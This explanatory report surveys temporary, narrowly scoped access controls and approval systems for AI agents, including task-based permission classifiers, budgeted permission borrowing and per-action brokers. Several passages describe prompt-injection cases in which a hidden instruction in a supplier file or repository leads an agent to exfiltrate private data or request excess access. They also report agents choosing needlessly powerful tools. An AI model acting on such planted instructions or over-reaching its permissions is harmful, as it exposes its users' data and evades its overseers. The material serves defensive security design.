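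The running copy of the agent can still be temporary. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, suggests starting a copy for one task, giving it only the credentials for that task, and shutting it down afterwards. This is probably the best compromise for the pipeline agent, because the logs and the eligibility stay attached to one name and anything the copy picked up from a supplier's file is lost when it shuts down, provided it has no lasting memory.

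### How an agent proves who it is without a credential

An agent must prove its identity to get a credential from the provisioning service, but proving its identity normally requires a credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the "bootstrap paradox". The crude solution is to put a password in the agent's settings, but this creates a standing secret, and anyone who copies it can request whatever the agent can.

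A better solution is for the platform that starts the agent to vouch for it. Microsoft describes this for agents that run on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many machines:

1. An administrator tells Azure to trust tokens from the company's Kubernetes system, and links one Kubernetes service account to one Azure identity.
2. Kubernetes starts the agent under that service account and supplies it with a signed token.
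3. Azure checks who signed the token and which account it names, then issues its own token for the linked identity.

Nobody has to store a password in the agent's code or settings. SPIFFE, an open standard that isn't tied to one cloud, does a similar job by giving each running program a short-lived certificate. According to *AI Identity* (2026), version 1.21 of HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, accepts these certificates directly, so an agent can get a secret during a task without a separate password for the vault.

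Some designs require more evidence. In *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent's program has to present a reference to its registration, its own key, evidence that someone approved its deployment, and proof that it holds the key. That key then authorizes a temporary key for one session. A one-time enrolment code isn't enough on its own because it might reach the wrong program, so the company has to send it over a channel that has already authenticated the recipient.

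The identity an agent starts with should permit little beyond requesting access, so that anyone who steals it can do little else. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a SPIFFE certificate to identify the running agent and a separate short-lived token to permit one class of action. Surapani and colleagues would issue the authority to act only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call.

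That is a real improvement, but it makes the decision on each request more important. All of these methods can establish which program is running, but not whether a supplier's file has just given it a new goal.

### Predicting permissions from the task

Companies normally decide access by role because working out new permissions for every task would take administrators too much time. Noyan argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which another program can read to predict the permissions each task needs.

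Noyan tested this with 600 written tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task has a label listing the permissions it needs, out of 15 that include reading a database and sending email outside the company. A permission counts for three points if it is high-risk, two if medium-risk and one if low-risk. There are four high-risk permissions, eight medium-risk and three low-risk, so an agent with all of them has an exposure of:

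(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31 points

The system applies up to three checks. Role limits cap the permissions that each department's agents can have. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then predicts the permissions for the task, and fixed rules remove certain combinations. The classifier is a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and the system requires a score of 0.8 to grant a high-risk permission but only 0.4 for a low-risk one.

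| Checks in use | Average points removed, out of 31 | Share of exposure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Role limits and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |
| All three checks | 26.15 | 84.4% |

The comparison is with an agent that always has all 15 permissions, which is a low bar. A company that already uses role limits is a fairer baseline, and adding the classifier there still removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

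However, a system that refused every permission would score 100% on this measure, so the score is useful only alongside the share of tasks that were denied a permission they needed. That share was 21% with the classifier alone and 23% with role limits added. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were really needed, should be at least 0.90. The classifier met the precision target, at 0.915, but its share of tasks lacking a permission was more than twice the limit. With only 100 test tasks, the true share for the combined system could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Even the low end is above 10%, so chance is unlikely to explain the missed target.

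A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't solve the problem. At the same confidence thresholds, it left 14% of tasks without a needed permission, but its precision fell to 0.865. Noyan tried six sets of thresholds with each model, and none met both targets. If the pipeline agent had the combined system's failure rate, it would get stuck or have to ask for help on almost one night in four.

Some unnecessary grants occur because the permissions are too broad. A single permission to read databases, which covers both price lists and customer records, accounted for a quarter of them. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would help more than improving the classifier. One variant used a fixed list of allowed recipients instead of the classifier to control external email, which reduced the share of tasks without a needed permission from 21% to 18%. The remaining errors involved many different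 permissions, so no other single change would fix them.

None of the test tasks was adversarial. An attacker who can alter a task's description can probably get the classifier to grant too much, as Noyan acknowledges. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it might do worse in a new one. The most serious difficulty for the pipeline agent is timing. The description "repair the shipments load" is written before anyone knows that the supplier has changed the date format, so it can't show whether the repair will involve changing a column.

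*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which leading models withheld permissions a task needed and granted others it didn't. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents a system that derives permissions from the wording of a task, and its authors had to rewrite some of their test tasks that were too vague. For example, an instruction to post in the "necessary channels" doesn't specify which channels a server should allow. The system alerts the user before it blocks a call, which is safer than guessing but brings back some of the interruptions that automatic permissions were supposed to avoid.

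In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and Mao have a language model propose short-lived permissions for the agent's current aim, and a program with fixed rules check them before any change takes effect. They report that this blocked the violations they tested without refusing legitimate actions. The fixed rules limit the damage from a bad proposal. Because the model can propose new permissions during the task, they don't all have to be predicted at the start.

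### Elastic least privilege

If nobody can predict exactly which permissions a task needs, the agent will have to ask for more while it works. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose what they call elastic least privilege, which lets the agent gain permissions this way but makes each extension harder to get than the last.

The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an "envelope", the most it can ever request, and the company's security team sets a "ceiling" of combinations that no agent may have. Inside those limits, the agent can borrow extra permissions, and it pays for them by the minute from a budget that slowly refills. The cost per minute depends on three things:

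- **Power.** Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. A more powerful permission also has a shorter maximum loan, which is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- **Closeness to a forbidden combination.** One rule forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. An agent with one of these pays 1.5 times the basic price, and an agent with two pays three times. The system refuses the third at any price.
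- **Repetition.** Each recent request raises the price of the next one, including requests that the system refused. The effect halves every 30 minutes.

When a temporary permission expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline permissions. It can also give a permission back early to conserve its budget.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa illustrate the idea with a simulated coding agent that has a budget of 600 units, refilling at five units a minute. The agent has to fix a fault in a public repository. It has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Being able to write to the repository as well counts as an outside channel, which triples the price and brings it to 12 units a minute, or 14 once the repetition charge applies. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for six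 minutes:

```
6 minutes of reading               6 × 1.5  =   9 units
6 minutes of reading and writing   6 × 14   =  84 units
                                   total       93 units
```

If the agent had held both permissions for 20 minutes from the start, its total would have been 20 × 12 = 240 units, and it would have had write access for more than three times as long.

In the second part of the simulation, a hidden instruction directs the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute. By the eighth, it is using 49.3 units of its budget a minute, and the budget can't cover a ninth. The system combines the ninth request and the next 21 into one question for the owner, who doesn't answer. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories it had obtained, out of a possible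 48. It tries twice to publish in a public repository, and the ceiling blocks both attempts.

These figures come from settings that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose to show how the scheme works, so they aren't evidence that it would stop a real attack. The budget does set a firm limit on borrowing. An agent that starts with a full budget can spend at most 600 + (60 × 5) = 900 units in an hour unless the owner approves more. But an agent can copy a repository in seconds, so access to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each is more than enough to read them all. In the simulation, the ceiling prevented the leak, not the budget. The ceiling depends on every tool being labelled correctly and on the agent having no other credentials that bypass the system.

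The scheme also assumes that agents will choose cheaper options when they can see the prices, but there is some reason to doubt this. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced a test of 544 tasks, each of which could be done with any of three ordinary tools or three more powerful ones. Six of the 11 agents tested chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks, according to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa.

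Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Each ordinary tool failed the first time with a temporary error and worked on a second try. The powerful tools always worked. Nothing enforced the labels, and no budget applied. The largest improvement came from the model Qwen3.5-397B:

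| Information in the prompt | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved the figure in the first column but barely changed the second. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and then used a powerful tool anyway. The instruction probably did more because it included advice to retry at the same level of privilege. Labels that gave each tool's response time instead of its privilege didn't reduce the use of powerful tools, so the content of the labels mattered.

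Models also reacted to failure very differently. Without labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it finished just 19.9%, because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem. Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in two out of five tasks even with labels and the instruction, so a company can't rely on labels to replace the limits that a provisioning service enforces. Newer models may behave differently.

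### Authorizing each action

An agent given access for a set period can do anything its permissions cover until the period ends. A company can instead approve or refuse each action just before the agent takes it. Surapani and colleagues favour this for agents because an approval can become outdated while its token is still valid. The task may be complete, the user may have changed the instructions, or the agent may have read something malicious. An action that made sense at the start of a job may not make sense many steps later.

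In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) built a system that ties authority to a single action. The agent has no credential for making changes, so it proposes a change, such as opening port 443 of a firewall to certain addresses. A separate service reviews the proposal and, if it approves, signs a certificate that states the operation, target, exact settings and validity period. The certificate also contains a single-use number.

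The agent then presents the certificate to the broker, which checks that:

- the signature is genuine and the certificate is still valid,
- the requested action matches the certificate exactly,
- nobody has revoked the certificate or changed the policy since,
- the system is still in the state that the reviewer saw,
- nobody has used the number before.

If someone has shut down that part of the network since the review, the broker refuses. Otherwise it creates a short-lived credential, makes the change itself and records the result. Unlike the token brokers described earlier, it never passes the credential to the agent.

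The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes. On AWS it lasts 15 minutes, the minimum, so it remains valid after the action it was created for. The broker limits this risk by restricting what the credential can do and by sending changes through its own checking service.

The broker blocked all 9,000 invalid requests that He and Yu sent it, 1,000 of each of nine kinds, including reused certificates and altered settings. After a revocation, it took up to 5.2 seconds to start refusing requests. These results depend on the cloud rejecting changes from anyone but the broker. If the agent still has an old administrator key, it can bypass every check.

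The broker typically added 28.2 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 136.9 on AWS. This delay is trivial for one firewall rule but adds up over many steps. If database updates had the same overhead, a repair that changed 60,000 rows one at a time would take an extra 28 minutes with the Kubernetes delay and more than two hours with the AWS delay. Batching the updates would reduce the total delay, but each approval would then cover more updates, as with credentials limited to a set number of operations.

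The broker also can't check whether an action is wise. If the reviewer approves a command that converts every date wrongly, the broker will run it exactly as approved. Per-action authorization therefore prevents an agent from doing anything other than what it proposed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the proposal is good.

A company can combine the two approaches according to risk. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow tokens for low-risk reading, server checks for medium-risk operations, and a person's renewed approval for payments, deletions and other high-risk actions. The pipeline agent could have half an hour of access to update rows. It could need a separate certificate to change a column, since it does this only once per repair and the change could break other programs that use the table.

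### Permissions that are dangerous together

Checking each permission or action separately can miss a danger that comes from the combination. During the repair, the pipeline agent reads a supplier's file, which might contain hidden instructions, and the shipments table, which holds customers' addresses. It might then request permission to email the supplier to ask about the new date format. Each of these is reasonable, but with all three, the agent could follow a hidden instruction in the file and email the addresses to the supplier.

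The programmer Simon Willison named this combination of untrusted content, private data and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a reported case in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Combining data can also produce sensitive information, even if nothing leaves the agent. Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts could work out relationships that none of the four sources reveals on its own.

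Time limits may not stop an agent from combining permissions it holds at different times. Suppose the agent can read the shipments table until 3:35 and receives permission to send email at 4:00. It never has both permissions at once, but addresses from the table may still be in its working memory when it writes the email. An approver who sees only the email request has no reason to refuse it.

Elastic least privilege deals with this by attaching labels to the agent's session. Once the agent has had access to sensitive data, the session stays labelled until the company clears the agent's memory, even if the permission has ended. In the simulation, the agent tried a second time to publish after losing access to the private repositories, and the system still refused. The rule also blocks legitimate work. For example, an agent that has to move private code to a public repository would need an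 exception from its owner.

Noyan tested a simpler version, the fixed rules that formed the experiment's third check. One rule removes the permission to make web requests from any agent that can also read databases, except in the data and analytics department, where the company's policy allows both. The rules changed nothing while the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair of permissions at the thresholds in use. Noyan then removed the classifier to test the rules as a backup. They reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

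Of the 57 tasks that the rules blocked, 56 were harmless because they didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules blocked them because the department's role limits included both. Noyan therefore suggests applying such rules during the task, so that an agent loses the second permission only after it has used the first. The pipeline agent could then email the supplier on nights when it had not read any addresses. Noyan hasn't tested this version, which would require a reliable record of everything the agent had done.

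The company could also divide the work between agents. Microsoft recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and making repairs. One agent could read the supplier's file and choose the new date format from a fixed list. A second agent, which never sees the file, could then use that choice to repair the table. An instruction hidden in the file could still make the first agent choose the wrong format, but it couldn't reach the second agent through a field that accepts only the listed formats.

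## Who approves a request and who controls the approval system

Limits on scope and time reduce the damage an agent can do with a privilege, but a person or system must still decide whether to grant each request. For the table repair, the company could approve requests automatically, require approval from one engineer or several people, or keep an emergency route that skips approval.

| Approval design | What it can stop | What it misses | Delay before the repair |
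|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Requests from ineligible principals, or for too much access or time | Any permitted request from a compromised agent | About two minutes, while the role takes effect |
| One approver | Also requests that don't fit the facts | Convincing requests, and an attacker who controls the approver's account | Minutes if the approver is awake, hours if not |
| Several approvers | Also some mistakes by one approver, and one compromised approver | Requests that convince everyone | At least as long as the slowest approver takes |
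| Emergency access | The same as automatic approval | Any permitted request from a responder's account | About two minutes |

### Automatic approval and a single approver

In Google's Privileged Access Manager, an administrator can let requests for access take effect without approval. The service still checks each request against the entitlement and records the grant. But it can't distinguish a compromised agent from one that hasn't been compromised, so an attacker who controls the agent can get write access at any hour. Automatic approval therefore suits access whose misuse the company could quickly notice and undo.

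An engineer on call can check facts that aren't in the entitlement, such as whether the shipments load failed. If the agent requests the payments table on a night when only the shipments load failed, the engineer should refuse. But an agent that has just read a hidden instruction in a supplier's file can send the same request it would send on any other night.

Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* says that approvers can't approve their own requests. The rule only compares accounts, so an engineer who directs the pipeline agent could tell it to request access and then approve the request. To prevent this, the company has to keep the agent's operators off the list of approvers, which is awkward in a small team because the operators know the pipeline best.

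The delay depends mostly on whether the approver is available. In one of Google's sample records, the approver refuses a request after 96 seconds. In another, a request with the reason "Emergency service for outage" waits 19 hours and 52 minutes for approval. These records are only illustrations, but Google's rules allow a wait that long because an unscheduled request lapses only after 24 hours. Microsoft also gives approvers 24 hours to act on requests for its directory roles, and customers can't change that limit.

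A late approval can also do harm. Suppose the engineer sleeps through the 3:00 alert and a colleague repairs the table by hand at 7:00. If the engineer then approves the old request at 8:00, the agent gets half an hour of write access with nothing to repair. The agent's program should withdraw an unanswered request after perhaps 20 minutes, alert a backup approver and submit a new request. Planned work is easier because a scheduled request doesn't lapse until its start time. If the agent schedules the monthly rewrite seven days ahead, the approvers have a week to review it.

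### Several approvers

Google Cloud lets an administrator require two successive levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each, for a maximum of ten. Two levels require the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, and the feature is in preview. For the table repair, the engineer on call could approve at the first level and the person responsible for customer data at the second. Google Cloud recommends a second approver to reduce the risk that one administrator, or one compromised account, approves malicious access.

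A second approver also catches some honest mistakes, but fewer than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes were independent, two approvers would both accept only 10% × 10% = 1%. But a request that convinces one person will often convince another for the same reason. The last column assumes that half of each approver's mistakes are of this kind, so 5% of bad requests fool everyone:

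| Approvals required | Bad requests accepted if mistakes are independent | Bad requests accepted if 5% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

With these assumed figures, a third approver who reads the same request adds almost nothing. An approver who looks at different evidence, such as the supplier's file instead of the agent's stated reason, would probably help more.

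Requiring more approvers also blocks more good requests, because one refusal ends the request. If each approver independently refuses 2% of good requests by mistake, a good request that needs ten approvals fails about 18% of the time.

Google notifies the second-level approvers only after the first level has finished, so the delays add up. If the engineer approves at 3:05 and the person responsible for customer data reads the email at 8:00, the agent can start at about 8:02 and finish at 8:22, nearly five hours later than with one approver. When both people are available, the company can save time by putting them in one level that requires two approvals. If one takes 10 minutes and the other 15, the request then waits 15 minutes instead of 25.

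A company can easily write an approval rule that nobody can satisfy. Google Cloud warns that a request gets stuck if it needs more approvals than the approving group has members. A request under one of Google Cloud's own sample entitlements can also get stuck. The first level needs three approvals from Alex or the development team, and the second needs one from Alex. An approver can approve a request only once, so if Alex approves at the first level, nobody can approve at the second. A company should test every new entitlement with a trial request before an agent depends on it.

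### Emergency access

Companies need another way to grant access when approvers are too slow. On Google Cloud, they can create an entitlement that lets selected responders activate a role without approval but still requires a reason. At the marketing software company Emarsys, staff need sign-off from peers or managers during business hours but get full access without approval during on-call hours, according to the company's *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*.

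This removes the delay at night, when approvers are hardest to reach. But if business hours cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week, approval protects the company only 24% of the time. An attacker with a stolen on-call account could wait until evening. Smaller roles and shorter durations on the emergency entitlement would limit the damage.

The pipeline agent should not be eligible for the emergency route. If it were, an attacker who controlled the agent could use that route to bypass the normal approval. When the agent can't get approval in time, it should alert a person, who can use emergency access under their own name.

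Nobody reviews an emergency request beforehand, so someone other than the user should review it soon afterwards. Privileged Access Manager can email chosen people when a grant starts and ends, but Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* explains that an administrator can turn these emails off. The company should therefore also send the audit logs to a team that doesn't use the emergency route.

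An emergency entitlement doesn't help if Privileged Access Manager fails, because the same service has to activate it. For such failures, the company needs an account outside the service, with permanent access and closely guarded credentials. Because that access is permanent, any use of the account should trigger an alarm.

### When approval becomes routine

One repair request a night is easy to review carefully. If the agent made a request every minute and each took two minutes to check, reviewing them all would take 48 hours of work a day, and the approvers would have to stop checking most requests.

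Good measurements are hard to find for the common claim that tired approvers accept almost any access request. The closest evidence here comes from a different kind of review at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that automated monitors flagged problems in some of the company's training environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which its models learn. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

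Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, much like an approver with too many requests. But the company doesn't give an error rate or say that the reviewers were tired, and dismissing a warning is a different task from approving access. This is weak evidence about access approvers, although it shows that a person reviewing the results of an automated check can make the outcome worse.

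Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A company could similarly require approvers to record what they checked. Google Cloud lets administrators require a reason from approvers, but the reason in one of its sample approvals, "Access allowed under existing policy", would fit almost any request. The number of the failed load would be more useful. The company could also test its approvers by occasionally sending them a harmless request that they should refuse.

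### Letting software approve

Google Cloud can also let service accounts and agent identities approve requests. The option is off by default, and turning it on requires a settings administrator role on the organisation. Google Cloud suggests using these approvers to check tickets in a company's system for tracking incidents and changes. For the table repair, a simple approving program could follow this rule:

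```
APPROVER  "ticket-checker"  for repair-delivery-tables
  approve if  the ticket exists and is open
              AND the monitoring system created it
              AND it names the table in the request
              AND it is less than one hour old
              AND no earlier request has used it
  otherwise   leave the request for the engineer on call
```

The agent would include the ticket number in its reason, and the program would look up the ticket itself. Looking up the ticket is a much stronger check than confirming that the number has the right format. The second condition matters because otherwise an agent that can open tickets could create its own evidence.

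A program like this can answer within seconds and applies the same rule at any hour. It can also check details that a busy engineer would skip, such as whether an earlier request used the same ticket. If the company lists the program and the engineer as approvers at the same level and requires only one approval, the program can handle clear cases and the engineer reviews only the rest.

A genuine ticket doesn't establish that the agent requesting access is safe to trust. A supplier that hides an instruction in its file can also change the file's format, which makes the load fail and the monitoring system open a genuine ticket. The program would correctly verify the failure and approve access for an agent that is about to follow the supplier's instruction.

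An AI model could look further by reading the log, the supplier's file and the agent's reason. But an attacker could then use the supplier's text to influence the approving model, just as they could influence the agent it is supposed to check. The agent might copy a sentence from the file into its reason, such as a false statement that the data team has already agreed to the change. In a working draft on AI security, ekr (2026) argues that nobody knows how to secure agentic AI systems completely, and treats any third-party input as potentially malicious.

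The requesting agent and the approver may also fail together. If both run on the same model, a hidden instruction that misleads one could well mislead the other. They might also share a misconception, such as that the repair needs access to the whole dataset. Google's ban on self-approval doesn't prevent this, because the two can run under different identities. Using another developer's model for one of them might make shared failures less likely, but the company would have to test that with requests designed to fool both.

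The approving model is safer if it receives only fixed fields, such as the table, role and duration, and collects evidence from systems that the requesting agent can't change. For access to sensitive data, the company can make the model the first approver and a person the second. The model then rejects requests with no matching ticket before they reach the person. The person still has to check the remaining requests independently, because it is tempting to assume that the model has already found any problem.

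In an emergency, an administrator can stop these approvers by turning off machine approval. Requests that need their approval then no longer go through, and an entitlement with no human approvers becomes unusable. Projects inherit the setting unless they override it, so an administrator who turns it off for the organisation may also have to turn it off in some projects.

An approving account can also look less powerful than it is. Google Cloud says approvers need no permissions specific to Privileged Access Manager. The ticket checker might have no role on the production tables, so a review of role bindings could miss it. But anyone who controls it can approve the agent's access, so the company should protect and monitor it as a privileged account.

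### The provisioning service's own power

Approval matters only if nobody can easily bypass or change the system that enforces it. To add a temporary role binding, the provisioning service must already have permission to edit the project's access policy. If that permission were temporary too, another system would need permanent permission to grant it. A company can restrict this permanent permission or move it to another system, but can't eliminate it.

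A company on Google Cloud has to exempt the provisioning service's account from its deny policies and let the account through any network perimeters set up with VPC Service Controls. If an administrator gives the account its role on the whole organisation, every folder and project inherits the role. Setting the service up only for the projects that need it would reduce its reach.

The people who write entitlements are as important as those who approve requests. Google Cloud requires them to have both an administrator role for Privileged Access Manager and a role that can change access policies. They could remove the approval step from the pipeline agent's entitlement, or skip the entitlement and give the agent permanent write access. Microsoft's system has a similar weak point if activating a role depends on a Conditional Access policy, which sets requirements for signing in. Whoever manages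 that policy can change or remove the requirements. Microsoft advises treating these administrators as highly privileged.

Buying a provisioning service from another company doesn't remove the problem. BeyondTrust's *Google Integrations* describes how the company's product Entitle connects to Google Cloud. The set-up program defines an organisation-level role, gives it to a new service account on one chosen project, and downloads the account's key to the administrator's machine. Anyone who copied that key could act as the service account without sending Entitle a request. The administrator should move the key to secure storage and delete the local copy.

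### Separate accounts in JIT Groups

JIT Groups, the open-source application for temporary group membership, limits the provisioning service's power by dividing a company's cloud into environments. Each environment has its own policy document and its own service account. With three environments, the arrangement might look like this:

```
JIT GROUPS APPLICATION
  can impersonate  jit-development   edits access in development
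  can impersonate  jit-production    edits access in production
  can impersonate  jit-payroll       edits access in payroll
```

To give a group a role, the application impersonates the environment's service account and uses it to edit the resource's access policy. *JIT Groups, or what's next for the JIT Access project* explains that a policy document can therefore grant access only to resources whose access policies that account can edit. If someone on the development team mistakenly adds a production role to the development policy document, the application can't create the role binding, because the development environment's service account, jit-development, can't edit production access policies.

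Google Cloud says this design helps ensure that "no single service account has direct access to all resources". The application still has indirect access because it can impersonate all three accounts, and anyone who takes control of it could change access in every environment. It can also manage the company's security groups. The separation protects well against a faulty policy or the theft of one environment's credentials, but much less against an attack on the application itself.

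Each service account is also powerful within its own environment. According to Google Cloud's *Add an environment*, an administrator has to give the account permission to modify access policies there. The application can't edit its own policy documents, so a fault in its web interface doesn't by itself let an attacker rewrite the approval rules. This protection is weaker if one environment covers the whole organisation, because that environment's service account could change access to the project that holds the policy document. An attacker who controlled the account could then get permission to edit the document.

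Passing recommends keeping the policy documents in a code repository where colleagues review each change. An automated system then copies the approved version to the application, where it takes effect within about a minute. Anyone who can approve code in that repository can change who approves access. The automated system also needs protection because it can replace the policy.

Even if people decide every access request, AI can still be involved in reviewing changes to the approval system. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. By August 2026, Anthropic was also running automated reviews of changes to its infrastructure code before they took effect. A company that follows this example should still require people to review any change to its approval rules, because one bad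 change could let many bad requests through.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic approve access

AI companies have to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

OpenAI built its own provisioning service, AccessManager, which sends each request to the approvers specified in a policy, according to the company's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Access to storage that contains model weights needs approval from more than one person, and access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it.

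OpenAI also added GPT-4 to AccessManager to help people request narrower access. When a user searched for a resource, the model suggested roles that would provide access to it, so the user had less reason to choose a broad one. GPT-4 didn't approve requests. The user could reject a bad suggestion, and so could the approvers if the role required approval. This is a sensible use of a model because people still check its suggestions, although a hurried user and approver might both accept the wrong role. OpenAI gave no figures for how much narrower the requests became.

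OpenAI's 2026 job notice *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* described plans to extend the service to agents. OpenAI wants routine access to be automatic, sensitive access to have a time limit, and emergency access to be rare. It also wants agents to get permissions for particular actions without sharing credentials, and records to show who or what was responsible. These are goals for the new manager, so they don't establish how much OpenAI has already built.

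OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company has reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges. This was part of a wider effort to improve security after an incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applies to a model's activity rather than to access requests, but it has the same safe default as a request that lapses when nobody answers.

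In July 2023, Anthropic proposed a similar approach in which nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even new AI companies without large resources could do this.

By May 2025, Anthropic required two-party authorization for access to its model weights. An employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, so an attacker can't rely on an approval from weeks earlier. Access ends automatically after a limited period. According to Anthropic, these controls make it less likely that the compromise of one user's account will expose the weights. Two employees working together could still gain access, as could an attacker who deceives the second person.

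Anthropic describes this rule as applying to employees, but software also needs access to the weights, for example to load a model onto the servers that run it for users. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but it didn't say it had removed all such access.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic says its protections will remain at least as rigorous as those already in place. By January 2027, it also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". These searches could reveal when an agent gets approval for a legitimate task and later misuses its access, which an approver can't detect from the request alone.

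## How far temporary access removes standing privilege

Approvals, expiry times and narrow roles all serve one argument for making privileged access temporary:

1. An attacker who controls the pipeline agent can do only what the agent's permissions allow at that moment, and so can an agent that makes a mistake.
2. Temporary access shortens the time during which those permissions include anything dangerous.
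3. The agent can't regain the dangerous permissions without passing a check that would stop an attacker or a mistaken agent.

If all of this is true, the expected harm falls. The size of the reduction depends mostly on the check, as a worked example shows.

### The exposure calculation

An agent that repairs tables for 20 minutes once a week needs write access 0.2% of the time (20 of 10,080 minutes). If it has a permanent write role, a thief who briefly gets hold of its credentials can write to the tables no matter when the theft happens. If the company removes the role between repairs, a thief who has the credentials at a random moment has about a 1 in 500 chance of being able to write.

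Many attackers can afford to wait, however. One who controls the agent for a day can do nothing until the agent starts a repair, then use its access. This works if the attacker's time in control overlaps with the repair at any point, so the chance of success is:

(minutes of control + 20) ÷ 10,080, up to a maximum of 100%

The attacker can also request write access directly. The table below gives the attacker's chance of getting it by either route, assuming one repair at the same time each week and one request by the attacker.

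| Attacker controls the agent for | Permanent role | Approver refuses every bad request | Approver accepts one bad request in ten | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 100% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 100% |
| One day | 100% | 14.5% | 23.0% | 100% |
| One week | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Automatic approval removes the gain, because an attacker can request the role, wait about two minutes for it to take effect and start writing. A careful approver restores much of the gain, but only against attackers whom the company detects quickly. An attacker who stays for a week will be present when the role is granted for a genuine repair, and can use that grant without requesting anything.

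These figures also assume that the attack starts at a random time. If an attacker hides an instruction in a supplier's file, the agent reads it just when it needs write access for a repair, so the 0.2% figure means very little.

### Where a time limit does little

An attacker may need only seconds of access. Deleting PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a 20-minute repair leaves time for 133 such deletions, and a ten-minute repair would leave time for 66.

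A busy agent may need write access for most of the day. If the pipeline agent repairs a table every half hour and each repair takes 20 minutes, it needs write access for 16 hours out of 24. If each grant lasts half an hour and nobody ends it early, the agent has write access all day.

Narrow grants still help this agent. If each grant covers one table out of 400 and ends with the repair, the agent has (16 ÷ 24) ÷ 400 = 0.17% of the access that a permanent role on every table would give it. That is slightly less than the 0.2% for an agent that can write to all 400 tables for 20 minutes a week. Limiting scope can reduce access as much as limiting time, at least until an attacker starts requesting access to other tables.

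Temporary access doesn't prevent most mistakes, because they happen while a principal is working and has access. Gartner's *Why and How to Prioritize Privileged Access Management* lists administrators' mistakes among the risks of privileged access, along with attackers who gain privileges they shouldn't have. If an agent converts every date wrongly during an approved repair, the time limit makes no difference. The limit does prevent some stray errors, such as when the agent tries to run a command meant for a test table on the production table outside the approved period.

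### Narrower scope, independent approval and reversible actions

Supporters of temporary access can reply that nobody should rely on the time limit alone. Narrower scope is the best protection against damage that takes seconds, but it is hard to work out which permissions an agent needs. Noyan's classifier left about a fifth of tasks without a necessary permission.

Companies can start by removing permissions that nobody uses. Bradbury, in *The Case for Zero Standing Privileges*, cites Microsoft research that found Azure applications use less than 10% of the permissions they have. Removing the rest doesn't require a request or an approver, and it protects the company both during and between repairs. It may not reduce risk by the same proportion, though, since the permissions still in use may include the most dangerous ones.

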